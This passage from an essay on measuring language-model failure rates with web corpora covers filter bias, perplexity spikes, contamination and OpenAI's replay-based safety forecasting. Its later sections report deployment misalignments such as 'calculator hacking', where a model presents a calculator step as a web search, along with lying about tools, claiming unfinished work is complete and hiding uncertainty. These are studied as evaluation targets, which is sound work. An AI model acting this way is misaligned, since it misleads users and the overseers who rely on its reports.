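A second experiment avoided this problem by using transcribed conversations, song lyrics and tweets, but it included no mainstream English for comparison. Most of the filters scored the conversations higher than the lyrics and tweets. Conversation transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAL in a corpus more than the filters do.

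School newspapers provide better evidence about filters because the kind of writing stays much the same while the place varies. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) studied the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. They point out that many filters use Wikipedia, books and newswire as examples of good text, so whoever picks the examples also decides whose language to exclude. *AboutMe* (2024) summarises their finding that the filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a wealthier, more educated or urban area.

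*AboutMe* extends the question to websites whose owners describe themselves. Filters scored the sites differently depending on the owner's social role and location, and the pattern varied with the filter's design and reference texts. Part of the effect came from the sites' subject matter. For instance, a filter that scores news highly also gives higher scores to the sites of people whose work produces news. A tester can't remove this bias by checking individual decisions for prejudice, because each page may have been rejected only for its subject.

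### How much results depend on the text

Whether a corpus represents the text people write matters because models behave differently on different kinds of text, sometimes extremely so. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models predict text from 546 domains, such as Wikipedia articles on the visual arts or a Reddit forum about building PCs. The study trained six models with a billion parameters each on about 150 billion tokens, varying only the training corpus: C4, mC4-en (another filtered web corpus), RefinedWeb, the Pile, RedPajama or Dolma. It removed training documents that overlapped with most of the test text and kept the order of training fixed.

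Magnusson and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the text. The model trained on C4 reached a perplexity of 391,171 on papers from the preprint server arXiv, as RedPajama stores them. Guessing at random among the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have done better. On peS2o, an overlapping collection of academic papers in Dolma, the same model had a perplexity of 14. The papers in RedPajama contain a lot of LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. Testers who sampled "academic papers" from these two corpora would have reached opposite conclusions about the model.

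The models trained on RefinedWeb and mC4-en had similar spikes elsewhere, with perplexities of 21,652 and 1,409 on a programming language for music. All three models with spikes were trained only on Common Crawl. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a single set of cleaning filters may have completely removed some types of language from the training text. The models that were also trained on books, papers or code mostly improved steadily in every domain.

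The overall ranking of the six models also depends on the mix of text. The three models trained only on Common Crawl had the worst combined scores, but Magnusson and colleagues had drawn about 100,000 tokens from each domain, and most domains weren't from Common Crawl. They note that this gives Common Crawl text far less weight than it has in most pretraining corpora. If each domain counts equally in an average, one extreme result can dominate it. RedPajama has seven domains in the benchmark, so a perplexity of 391,171 on one of them puts the average above 55,000 regardless of the other six.

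Perplexity can vary for reasons unrelated to what a text is about, so a high value is not in itself a failure. Among fringe websites, Magnusson and colleagues found high perplexity on Gab, where posts are short, and lower perplexity on 4chan, where whole threads were joined into long documents. They attribute most of the difference to length. A tester who finds more failures on tweets than on news should compare passages of equal length before attributing the difference to style.

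#### One neuron, three meanings

The choice of corpus can also mislead a tester about *why* a model does something. In 2021, researchers at Google investigated what individual neurons in BERT respond to. BERT, an older language model, represents a sentence as 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. A standard method is to run many sentences through the model, pick the ten that activate a given neuron most, and look for what they have in common.

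In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched 624,712 sentences from four datasets for those that most strongly activated neurons in a single BERT model. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to ones about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, it responded most strongly to descriptions of dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. Among sentences from online novels, it responded most strongly to ones about characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

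Other neurons behaved the same way. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators in a pair saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

In any one dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs had a word frequency that rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased. Only 1.9% of the pairs had this pattern in all four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that each dataset covers a narrow range of possible English sentences, and they advise researchers to test any interpretation on several datasets.

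A tester who reads failing passages can mistake a feature of the corpus for the cause of the failures. If Haiku's false corrections on a forum corpus all occur in homework threads, the tester may conclude that homework triggers them. In a corpus of business documents, the false corrections might all occur in invoices, and the tester may blame invoices instead. Each explanation would fit every failure in its own corpus, but the real trigger might be any request to check a number.

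A varied corpus is an obvious remedy. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that their study of GPT-2 and Pythia models may avoid the illusion, partly because its 10,000 prompts came from the Pile, which combines many sources. In the 50 cases they tabulate, the 20 prompts that most activated each neuron came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and from 4.3 on average. They had also chosen neurons tied to predicting a particular word, which they expected to behave more consistently.

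Neo and colleagues' argument is plausible, but they didn't test it by repeating the analysis on separate datasets. They also concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses all came from one kind of text. Mixing sources doesn't prevent this, because a search for the most extreme cases can still return 20 prompts from the same source. A tester can check an explanation more directly by looking for the failure separately in each part of the corpus, and then in a corpus that wasn't used to form the explanation.

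### Correcting the proportions

If a corpus contains the right kinds of text in the wrong proportions, the tester can measure the model's failure rate on each kind and reweight the rates to match the proportions in the text people write. A tester can do this with the toxicity bands in RealToxicityPrompts.

| Kind of text | Failure rate | Share of corpus | Share of target population |
|---|---|---|---|
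| Forum posts | 8% | 10% | 70% |
| News | 1% | 40% | 20% |
| Encyclopedia articles | 0.5% | 50% | 10% |

At the corpus shares, the overall failure rate is

0.10 × 8% + 0.40 × 1% + 0.50 × 0.5% = 1.45%,

and at the target shares

0.70 × 8% + 0.20 × 1% + 0.10 × 0.5% = 5.85%.

The rate on the target population is four times the rate on the corpus.

Reweighting makes the estimate depend heavily on text that the corpus has little of. In a random sample of 1,000 passages from this corpus, only about 100 would be forum posts, and the 8% would rest on eight failures. The standard error of the reweighted rate is

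√( Σ *wₖ*² *rₖ*(1 − *rₖ*) / *nₖ* ),

where *wₖ* is the target share of kind *k*, *rₖ* is the failure rate on it and *nₖ* is the number of passages tested. Here the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. If the tester instead draws 700 forum posts, 200 news stories and 100 encyclopedia articles, it falls to 0.7 points for the same amount of computing. It therefore pays to decide on the target population before drawing the sample, as Biber recommended.

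The tester often doesn't know the target shares. If the three kinds cover the whole population, the rate must still lie between 0.5% and 8%, the lowest and highest of the three rates. Reporting the rates separately lets readers apply their own shares.

#### The assumption behind reweighting

Adjusting the shares of each kind of text assumes that the model's failure rate on each kind is the same in the corpus and the target population. The model failed on 8% of the corpus's forum posts, so the adjustment uses 8% for the target's forum posts too. If the target's posts are more colloquial and the model fails on 12% of them, the true overall rate is 8.65%, and no adjustment of the shares will reveal the error.

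Texts with the same label can differ widely. "Academic papers" covered text with a perplexity of 14 and text with a perplexity of 391,171. "African American Language" covered text from native speakers and company accounts, as well as lists of rappers. Narrower categories make it safer to assume that the passages in a corpus represent their category, since posts from one gardening forum resemble each other more than forum posts in general do. But they leave fewer passages in each category, and the tester needs to know each category's share of the target text.

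#### Text with no counterpart

Reweighting can't help with text that the corpus lacks altogether. Let *u* be the share of the target population with no counterpart in the corpus, and *r*꜀ the reweighted failure rate on the rest. The failure rate on the missing text could be anything from 0 to 100%, so

(1 − *u*) *r*꜀ ≤ *r* ≤ (1 − *u*) *r*꜀ + *u*.

Suppose private messages, which the corpus lacks, make up a fifth of the target population, and the other four fifths have the mix in the table. The covered part contributes 0.8 × 5.85%, or about 4.7%, to the failure rate, and the missing part can add up to 20 points. The tester knows only that the failure rate lies between about 4.7% and 24.7%. The width of that range is always *u*, the missing share, so drawing more passages from the corpus doesn't narrow it.

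The tester could narrow the range by assuming a limit on the model's failure rate on the missing text. If that rate is at most 16%, twice the worst rate in the table, the upper end drops to 7.9%. But this limit is a guess, and a small sample of the missing text would be more useful. If the model fails on none of 50 private messages drawn at random from the missing fifth, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there is 5.8%. The upper end of the range then falls from 24.7% to about 5.8%, ignoring sampling error in the covered part.

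## Whether the model has already seen the text

The argument's fourth premise is that earlier training on the test text, or on near copies of it, has not made the model behave differently on that text than on other text. Such an effect is hard to rule out for web corpora, which contain more kinds of public writing than other collections do. That variety makes them attractive both to testers and to the developers who train models, so the closer a corpus comes to text in general, the more likely the model has already learned to predict it.

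Let *φ* be the share of the test passages that are familiar to the model. The measured failure rate is then

*r* = *φ* · *r*(familiar) + (1 − *φ*) · *r*(new).

If the model has already seen 60% of the passages, and it fails on 1% of those and 3% of the rest, the tester measures a failure rate of 1.8%. That is too low for text written next month, which will all be new to the model. It may also be wrong for actual use, because users paste in both famous speeches and new emails, in proportions the corpus doesn't show.

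Familiarity can also weaken the evidence from a test that finds no failures. Suppose a model passes on all 3,000 passages, but 1,800 of them are familiar and it never fails on familiar text. Only the other 1,200 are then evidence about new text, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate there is 0.25% instead of 0.10%. The weak conclusion doesn't depend on whether the text is familiar.

### Lower or higher

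A model fails less often on text it saw in training when the test rewards the continuation it learned. For example, a model given the first half of an encyclopedia article may supply the right dates because it learned the second half. This especially affects tests that score the probability a model gives to the writer's own words, because training raises that probability.

Memorisation raises the failure rate when the memorised text is itself the kind of output the test counts as a failure. A model that has memorised an abusive forum post may reproduce the abuse when a tester supplies the opening. This could have happened in RealToxicityPrompts, which took its prompts from OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training corpus.

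A model can also produce a memorised text instead of the right answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded one message, about a doctor of humanities who had founded a university and a newspaper, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

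Smaller slips of this kind are harder to notice. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word of an ordinary sentence so that people's names were "chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 decoded it as "changed for security reasons". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both restored the likelier sentence more often than they gave the correct one. The same problem could arise in a test if a web page reproduces a standard contract with one clause altered and the model summarises the standard clause instead.

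### Frequent words and probable sentences

Much of the evidence concerns how often a word or task occurs in training text, or how probable a sentence is. These are broader questions than whether the model has already seen a particular text. A model can assign high probability to a sentence it was never trained on.

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, on arithmetic and counted how often each number appears in the Pile. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was in the most frequent tenth of numbers than when it was in the least frequent tenth. For addition, the gap was 17 points.

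This is a correlation, and the most frequent small numbers probably include 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by for other reasons. That seems less likely to explain the difference of more than 20 points between 23 and 24. Even the "rare" numbers appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times, so GPT-J had plenty of exposure to all of them.

#### A cipher that should not depend on probability

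McCoy and colleagues chose tasks for which probability should be irrelevant. In rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places, every message has exactly one correct decoding. They explain why a language model might still favour probable answers using Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

For a cipher, P(input | output) should be zero for every answer but the right one. A model's estimates are never that exact, so P(output), the general probability of the answer, can determine which answer the model favors. Suppose a model estimates that the coded message is 20 times as likely if the word is "chanted" as if it is "changed", but that "changed" is 100 times as probable in such a sentence. Overall, "changed" is then five times as probable as "chanted".

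The results for GPT-4 fit this account.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy when probable or common | Accuracy when improbable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | The answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encode in rot-13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of the task | 42% | 23% |

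The sentence probabilities came from GPT-2, so the contrast between 51% and 13% doesn't depend on counts from any corpus. The preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), adds that the coded messages themselves were about equally probable in each condition. McCoy and colleagues did use open corpora to measure how common tasks were. They counted each cipher shift in C4 and found that 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with those shifts and fewer than 3% of those with any other shift.

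They also counted mentions of four Pig Latin variants in the Pile, which they treated as a proxy for the GPT models' training data. The counts were only 68, 46, 26 and 8, but the proportions were similar in C4.

The probable sentences came from Global Voices, a news site, so they had already been published online. For the less probable ones, the researchers had a model replace some of the words, and for the least probable they shuffled the result. These altered sentences had almost certainly never been published online. Some of the 51% may therefore reflect familiarity with the published sentences, and the experiment can't separate this from a general preference for fluent English.

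The passage in a corpus test is usually the input, and the input's probability had little or no effect on most of the tasks. The clear exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, which a model can only know from training. Familiar passages may therefore distort a test less than you would expect from the 51% and 13%, unless the model has to continue, copy or correct the passage, or recall facts about it.

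#### Newer models

In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern, with higher accuracy, in o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but did worse on the rare ones when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i".

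Later tests suggest that the effect depends on the model and the prompt. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on questions about plausible and implausible sentences with complicated structures. On hard questions about some of the more complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% when the sentences were plausible and from 15.6% to 60.8% when they were implausible, which removed the small advantage of plausibility. Gemini and DeepSeek models, however, gained more on the plausible sentences. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) generated prompts that spell out a strategy for the task, and these helped most with the less common cipher shifts. Much stronger models have appeared since o1, so its 47% is a poor guide to current models' scores.

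#### Rare words in the same grammar

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) provides a more controlled test of word frequency. It uses 67 kinds of sentence pair in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For each kind, White and Arase generated 1,000 pairs with common words, 1,000 with rare words and 1,000 with very rare words. The common words occur roughly 3,000 to 300,000 times per billion words of English, and the very rare ones roughly 16 to 160 times.

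As words became rarer, all seven base models gave the sentences steadily lower probabilities, but their accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points from common to very rare words. A large drop in probability can therefore leave the failure rate almost unchanged.

The average change is small, but some individual changes are larger. When the researchers asked models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy on one kind of passive fell by 15 points. To judge "Splicers weren't flounced", a model has to know that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. In other cases, rare words helped. Accuracy on one kind of verb agreement rose by 5 to 9 points, depending on the scoring method, apparently because common words have misleading associations.

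Part of the decline comes from the sentences themselves. Three native speakers also made more mistakes, and more often couldn't decide, on a sample of pairs that were mostly of kinds where models had got worse. Keeping only the pairs that at least two of the speakers judged as intended reduced the models' decline from 6.7 points to 4.2. White and Arase also took word frequencies from a general resource, so they don't know how often a given word appeared in any model's training data.

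Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, avoided that uncertainty by training the models themselves. They measured how well a training corpus matches the vocabulary of a test with

UCE = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log *P*(*w*), summed over the words *w* in the test,

where *Q*(*w*) is a word's share of the test and *P*(*w*) its share of the corpus. A lower value means a closer match. They then trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text from DCLM, a web corpus, keeping a smaller and better-matched part of it each time. Accuracy on the seven matched benchmarks rose at every step, by about 14 points per bit of UCE, but four other benchmarks showed no such trend. This is good evidence that resemblance between training text and test text improves scores, even when researchers measure the resemblance only in single words.

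### A case where leakage was not the cause

Odd results on public text can have causes other than the model having seen the text before. Psychologists who study reading use language models to calculate a word's surprisal, −log P(word | preceding text), and check how well it predicts the time people spend on the word. Surprisal from larger models predicts reading times worse than surprisal from smaller ones. Some researchers had suspected leakage, meaning that the reading passages were in the training data, so larger models had memorised them and assigned their words too little surprisal.

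In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) checked whether language models had already seen 158 passages from five reading studies. They indexed the part of the Pile used to train the Pythia models. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, so they indexed OpenWebText instead. For each passage, they found the longest run of tokens that also occurs in each corpus and counted how often it occurs there.

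Most passages shared only short runs of text with either corpus. Some passages from the Provo study appeared in full, but most of these appeared fewer than ten times. In the other studies, the few overlaps longer than 100 tokens appeared at most twice.

Oh and colleagues then trained three new models, with 28 to 162 million parameters, on about 21 billion tokens of Pile text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any passage. In all five studies, the larger models' surprisal still predicted reading times less accurately than the smaller models' did, so leakage can't be the whole explanation.

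Finally, they created leakage on purpose by training the new models further on the reading passages. The larger models' predictions of the text improved more and their fit to reading times worsened more, so severe leakage would have exaggerated the effect. A tester with an open model can similarly check how sensitive a failure is to familiarity by training a copy of the model on the test passages and rerunning the test. The result is probably an upper limit, because the copy was trained on the passages recently and repeatedly.

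Oh and colleagues note that matching tokens misses paraphrases, that all the text was English, and that GPT-2's real training data may differ from OpenWebText. The evidence is therefore stronger for Pythia, whose actual training data they searched, than for GPT-2. The retrained models were also far smaller than the largest models that show the effect, so for the largest models the case depends more on the search for overlaps.

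### Models with undisclosed training data

The developers of most commercial models don't disclose their training data. A tester who finds that Haiku wrongly corrects a sum in a forum thread can't look the thread up in Anthropic's data. Researchers have instead pooled open corpora as a substitute, as Nasr and colleagues did in 2023.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models 3,696 ordinary writing prompts. They measured how much of each answer lay in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear in 10 terabytes of public web text collected up to March 2022. The average was about 7% for the Gemini models and over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were comparable in real conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, although those involved older models.

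Some overlap is inevitable, since people also reuse stock phrases. To measure this, Aerni and colleagues collected stories and explanations from Reddit and film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training data ended. The median overlap for the human texts was zero in every category, while for the models it was as high as 7.5%. When models wrote news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the end of their training data as for later ones. This suggests that the models were drawing on memorised text as well as on the common language of news. However, long matches were rare. About 2.5% of outputs contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters.

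The study used the pooled corpora as a proxy for training data and the new posts as a proxy for natural text. Testers need to distinguish these uses because a corpus that works well for one can be a poor choice for the other.

| | Proxy for training data | Proxy for natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Stands in for | Everything the developer trained on | Text that people write for their own purposes |
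| Spam, templates and copied test questions | Belong in it, if the developer kept them | Should be left out |
| If text is missing | The tester mistakes familiar passages for new ones | The tester overlooks failures on that kind of text |

Pooling more corpora gives a better proxy for training data, but it cannot show that a passage is new to a closed model. Aerni and colleagues call their matches a lower bound because the models may have learned from newer or private text. A match doesn't prove that the model saw the passage either, because the developer may have filtered out the page.

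The search need not take many computing resources. Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, compressed the Pile into a 27-gigabyte index for checking whether a 50-character string is probably in the corpus. They found one entire document from a 2020 translation test, but caution that this doesn't show which models memorised it. To save space, the index stores only consecutive, non-overlapping strings, so a copied passage is certain to contain one only if it is at least 99 characters long.

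Other methods work without searching for the text. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) infers from public counts what is scarce in closed models' training data. Its five obscure programming languages have 340 to more than 60,000 times fewer GitHub repositories than Python. This works for a whole language but not for a single passage. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives a model the opening of a passage, samples several completions and measures how closely they match the real continuation. A close match suggests the model was trained on the passage, but it may also mean the passage is easy to predict.

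### Finding text the model has not seen

A tester who wants text the model hasn't seen has three main options: use text written after the model's training data ends, hold part of a corpus back from training, or remove test passages that overlap with the training data.

**Newer text** is the only option that works for closed models, but new pages can contain old text. In the study by Aerni and colleagues, some IMDb reviewers had plagiarised so heavily that human reviews averaged more than 7% overlap, although the median was zero. New text also describes events and products that the model has never encountered, so the model may fail on it more often because its knowledge is outdated, not because it hasn't memorised the passages. And new text is less likely to have been written by a person, because AI-written pages are common among recent ones.

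Older text that never went online would avoid both problems. One of the five reading studies used newspaper editorials that, unlike most of the other passages, are not generally available on the web. But such text is hard to collect in large amounts, and using it means losing the main convenience of a web corpus.

**Held-out splits** are parts of a corpus that developers keep out of training. Testers who use them don't have to guess about dates, but the splits work only for models whose developers respected them. A company that crawled the web itself may have collected the same pages. The training part can also contain copies of held-out documents. If a tester held out a random thousandth of the Pile's documents without removing duplicates, roughly two thirds of those documents would have an exact copy there. Held-out passages also come from the same sites and in the same style as the training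 text, so a model will probably do better on them than on text from elsewhere.

**N-gram decontamination** removes test items that share a sequence of *n* words, tokens or characters with the training data. A short *n* would reject nearly every passage for containing ordinary phrases. Marone and Van Durme found that, in a large part of the Pile, 79% of 10-character strings also occur elsewhere, compared with 7.5% of 25-character strings and 1.6% of 50-character strings. However, a long *n* misses lightly edited passages.

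In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) built a decontaminated test set from FineWeb called Natural Words in Context. It contains about 158,000 words, each in a sentence from the web. The models they tested were trained on OpenWebText or the Pile, so they used searchable indexes of both corpora to exclude items that appear in either.

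They also required that the word be at least the fifth in its sentence, that no word after the first be capitalised, and that a classifier estimate the chance of toxicity at 10% or less. These rules make the items cleaner but exclude most names, most insults and nearly every sentence with "I" in the middle. The items are natural and new to the models, but they don't represent FineWeb as a whole, let alone messages to a chatbot.

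Even after decontamination, the models' predictions still depended on their training data. Michaelov and colleagues could explain up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to these words from each word's frequency in the training corpus, how often it follows the preceding few words there, and how similar its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. A sentence can be new as a whole even when nearly all its parts are familiar. According to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), a model may still complete a text word for word after a filter has removed every passage that counts as a match.

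This matters less when the target population is ordinary sentences, because new emails also consist mostly of familiar phrases. The tester then only needs to remove the effect of the model having learned whole passages. With an open model, the simplest check is to compare failure rates on passages that are in the training data and passages that are not, matched for site, subject and length. With a closed model, the tester can compare passages from the same sites from before and after the training cutoff, though this introduces uncertainty about dates. About 770 independent passages in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 3%.

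## Whether failure rates on corpus text predict failures in use

The argument's fifth premise is that failure rates measured on the corpus predict failure rates in use. It can be false even if the other four premises are true.

The failure rate on the corpus can differ from the failure rate in use for two reasons. Users may supply a different mix of contexts, which changes the distribution *D*. The product may also run the model with different tools, settings or filters than the test did, which changes the failure probability *f* for the same text.

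### What people send

*Consent in Crisis* (2024) compared the websites in C4 with the requests in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens from C4's largest sites and about 12% of the tokens across all of C4, but fewer than 1% of the requests concerned news or current affairs. More than 30% of the conversations asked for creative writing such as stories, poems or role-play, which web corpora contain little of. Sexual role-play alone made up 12%, but the makers of the corpora had filtered out most sexual text.

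Reweighting the corpus by subject would not remove this difference, because corpus text and user prompts also differ in form. Much of a web corpus looks more like models' responses than users' prompts. For example, someone who wants a ghost story may type a single sentence, while a ghost story in the corpus resembles the answer they want.

Agents, models that act through tools, have contexts even less like a web page. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of 635,886 coding-agent sessions from GitHub, contains about 45 tool calls per session, such as opening a file or running a command. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which covers developers who chose to share their sessions, agents made about nine tool calls for every message a person typed. Midway through such a session, the context is probably mostly code, error messages and the agent's own earlier output.

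Some failures in use also depend on what the user wanted. *MonitrLLM* (2026) found failures in 45 of 194 real conversations, and most could be recognised only with the user's own note on the outcome. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete some data. The request was ambiguous, the macro deleted entire rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user complained. A corpus passage has no user to report such a mistake, so a test on corpus text will miss failures of this kind.

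### Where models read web pages

Failure rates on corpus text most plausibly predict failures in use when web pages enter the model's context, as they do when a chatbot searches the web before answering. *Consent in Crisis* notes that OpenAI has one crawler for training data and another for users' questions.

People also paste text into their messages. According to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary from United Nations University, writing tasks make up 24% of messages. In two-thirds of those, or about 16% of all messages, users ask the model to edit, translate or otherwise change text they supplied. Much of that text is probably their own, such as a draft email, so pasted web pages must account for a smaller share of messages.

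A tester can approximate real use of a model that summarises web pages by giving it a request for a summary followed by a whole page from the corpus. The mix of pages still needs care, because a search engine returns some pages far more often than others, and people search for recent events that a pre-2022 corpus lacks.

### Replaying private conversations

Developers can make their tests more like real use by drawing on their own conversation logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message and has the new model write the next answer. Another model grades the answers for 20 kinds of failure, from sexual content to false claims of having finished a task. The share of answers that fail is the predicted failure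 rate, which OpenAI can check against real conversations after release.

The researchers express the error of a forecast as a factor:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast).

A forecast of twice or half the actual rate has an error of 2. Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each failure would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. Replay was closer for only 11 of the 20 failures, though it did better on those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8 of 11.

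Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts on which earlier models had failed. Like the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts, these prompts are natural text but were not sampled in their natural proportions. The comparison covered 13 cases in which a failure became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the results showed no change in either direction. In another miss, failures on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% with GPT-5.2 to 2.9% with GPT-5.4, while the rate in use fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 answers. Real user prompts selected for difficulty can therefore mislead testers even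 about whether a failure is becoming more common.

#### The right text in the wrong setting

The largest error involved what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which its models sometimes use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the step as a web search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The text was not the main cause of this error.

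To separate the causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two factors:

forecast / actual = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual rate).

The first factor reflects the change in what users sent, and the second differences between the test setup and the product. With a perfect setup, the largest error for any failure would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the setup must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that they generated the answers with different software from the product's, a mismatch they say they have since fixed.

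This problem is worse for outside testers. If they send passages to a model without a browser, calculator hacking can't occur, however well they chose the passages.

### The WildChat validation

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public set of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users got free access to the models through a page on Hugging Face in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well failure rates on these conversations match rates in current use.

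Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations dated between April 2023 and May 2024. Five OpenAI models (o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) each wrote a new final answer for every conversation, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for 19 kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting failure rates with those in ChatGPT traffic, which they estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

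For 95% of the predictions, the WildChat rate was within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the actual rate, or a factor of about 11 in either direction. If the WildChat rate is 10 failures per 100,000 answers, the actual rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. The margin is wide, but the failure rates range over four orders of magnitude. The best-fit line had a slope of 1.2, close to the 1 that proportional rates would give. The correlation was 0.65, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

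Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, because certain failures are rare with any model and almost any prompts. Ranking models correctly on a single failure is harder. For each of 18 failures, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their WildChat rates and by their actual rates, and the rank correlation averaged 0.57. This is well above chance, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat rates correctly identified the better of two models in only 63.9% of comparisons, when guessing would be right half the time. A tester can use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but it is weak evidence for preferring one OpenAI model to another.

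WildChat can also reveal failures that its original conversations don't contain. GPT-5.1 was the first model to show calculator hacking, and it did so about as often on WildChat as in use, even though the WildChat conversations were with models from years earlier.

#### Where the predictions failed

Sheahan and Carroll judged six of the 19 failures most relevant to agentic work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting work as complete. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest. That gap can't be typical of the six, because the average error across the eight misalignment categories, which include all six, was only 3.6. A few very large errors probably account for most of the gap. Predictions for the six were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for random variation in rare events.

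They attribute the difference to WildChat's short and mostly non-agentic conversations. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. The setup may also have contributed. Calculator hacking, one of the six failures, was the one that GPT-5.4's replay of recent private conversations predicted worst, mainly because the setup differed from the product.

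#### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI ran this validation on its own models, with its own grader, against logs that nobody outside the company can inspect. The logs also cover only part of the models' use, because Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, developers who use the API, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

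Using the same grader for both sources can make their failure rates look more alike than they are. Suppose a failure truly occurs in 2 of 100,000 answers on WildChat and 10 of 100,000 in use, a fivefold error. If the grader also wrongly flags 20 of every 100,000 good answers, the measured rates are about 22 and 30, and the error appears to be only 1.4-fold. The effect is largest for the rarest failures. OpenAI had validated its graders, but even a very accurate grader can have a false-positive rate this high.

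Outside testers also can't see the models' private reasoning, which the grader used to judge misalignment. Without it, the average error for misalignment failures rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the tests by Williams and colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the post by Sheahan and Carroll, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader that can't see a model's reasoning has difficulty telling that the model hid its doubts.

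The result may not extend to other companies' models either. Williams and colleagues point out that WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it could be unusually predictive of how OpenAI's models behave.

### From chat logs to web pages

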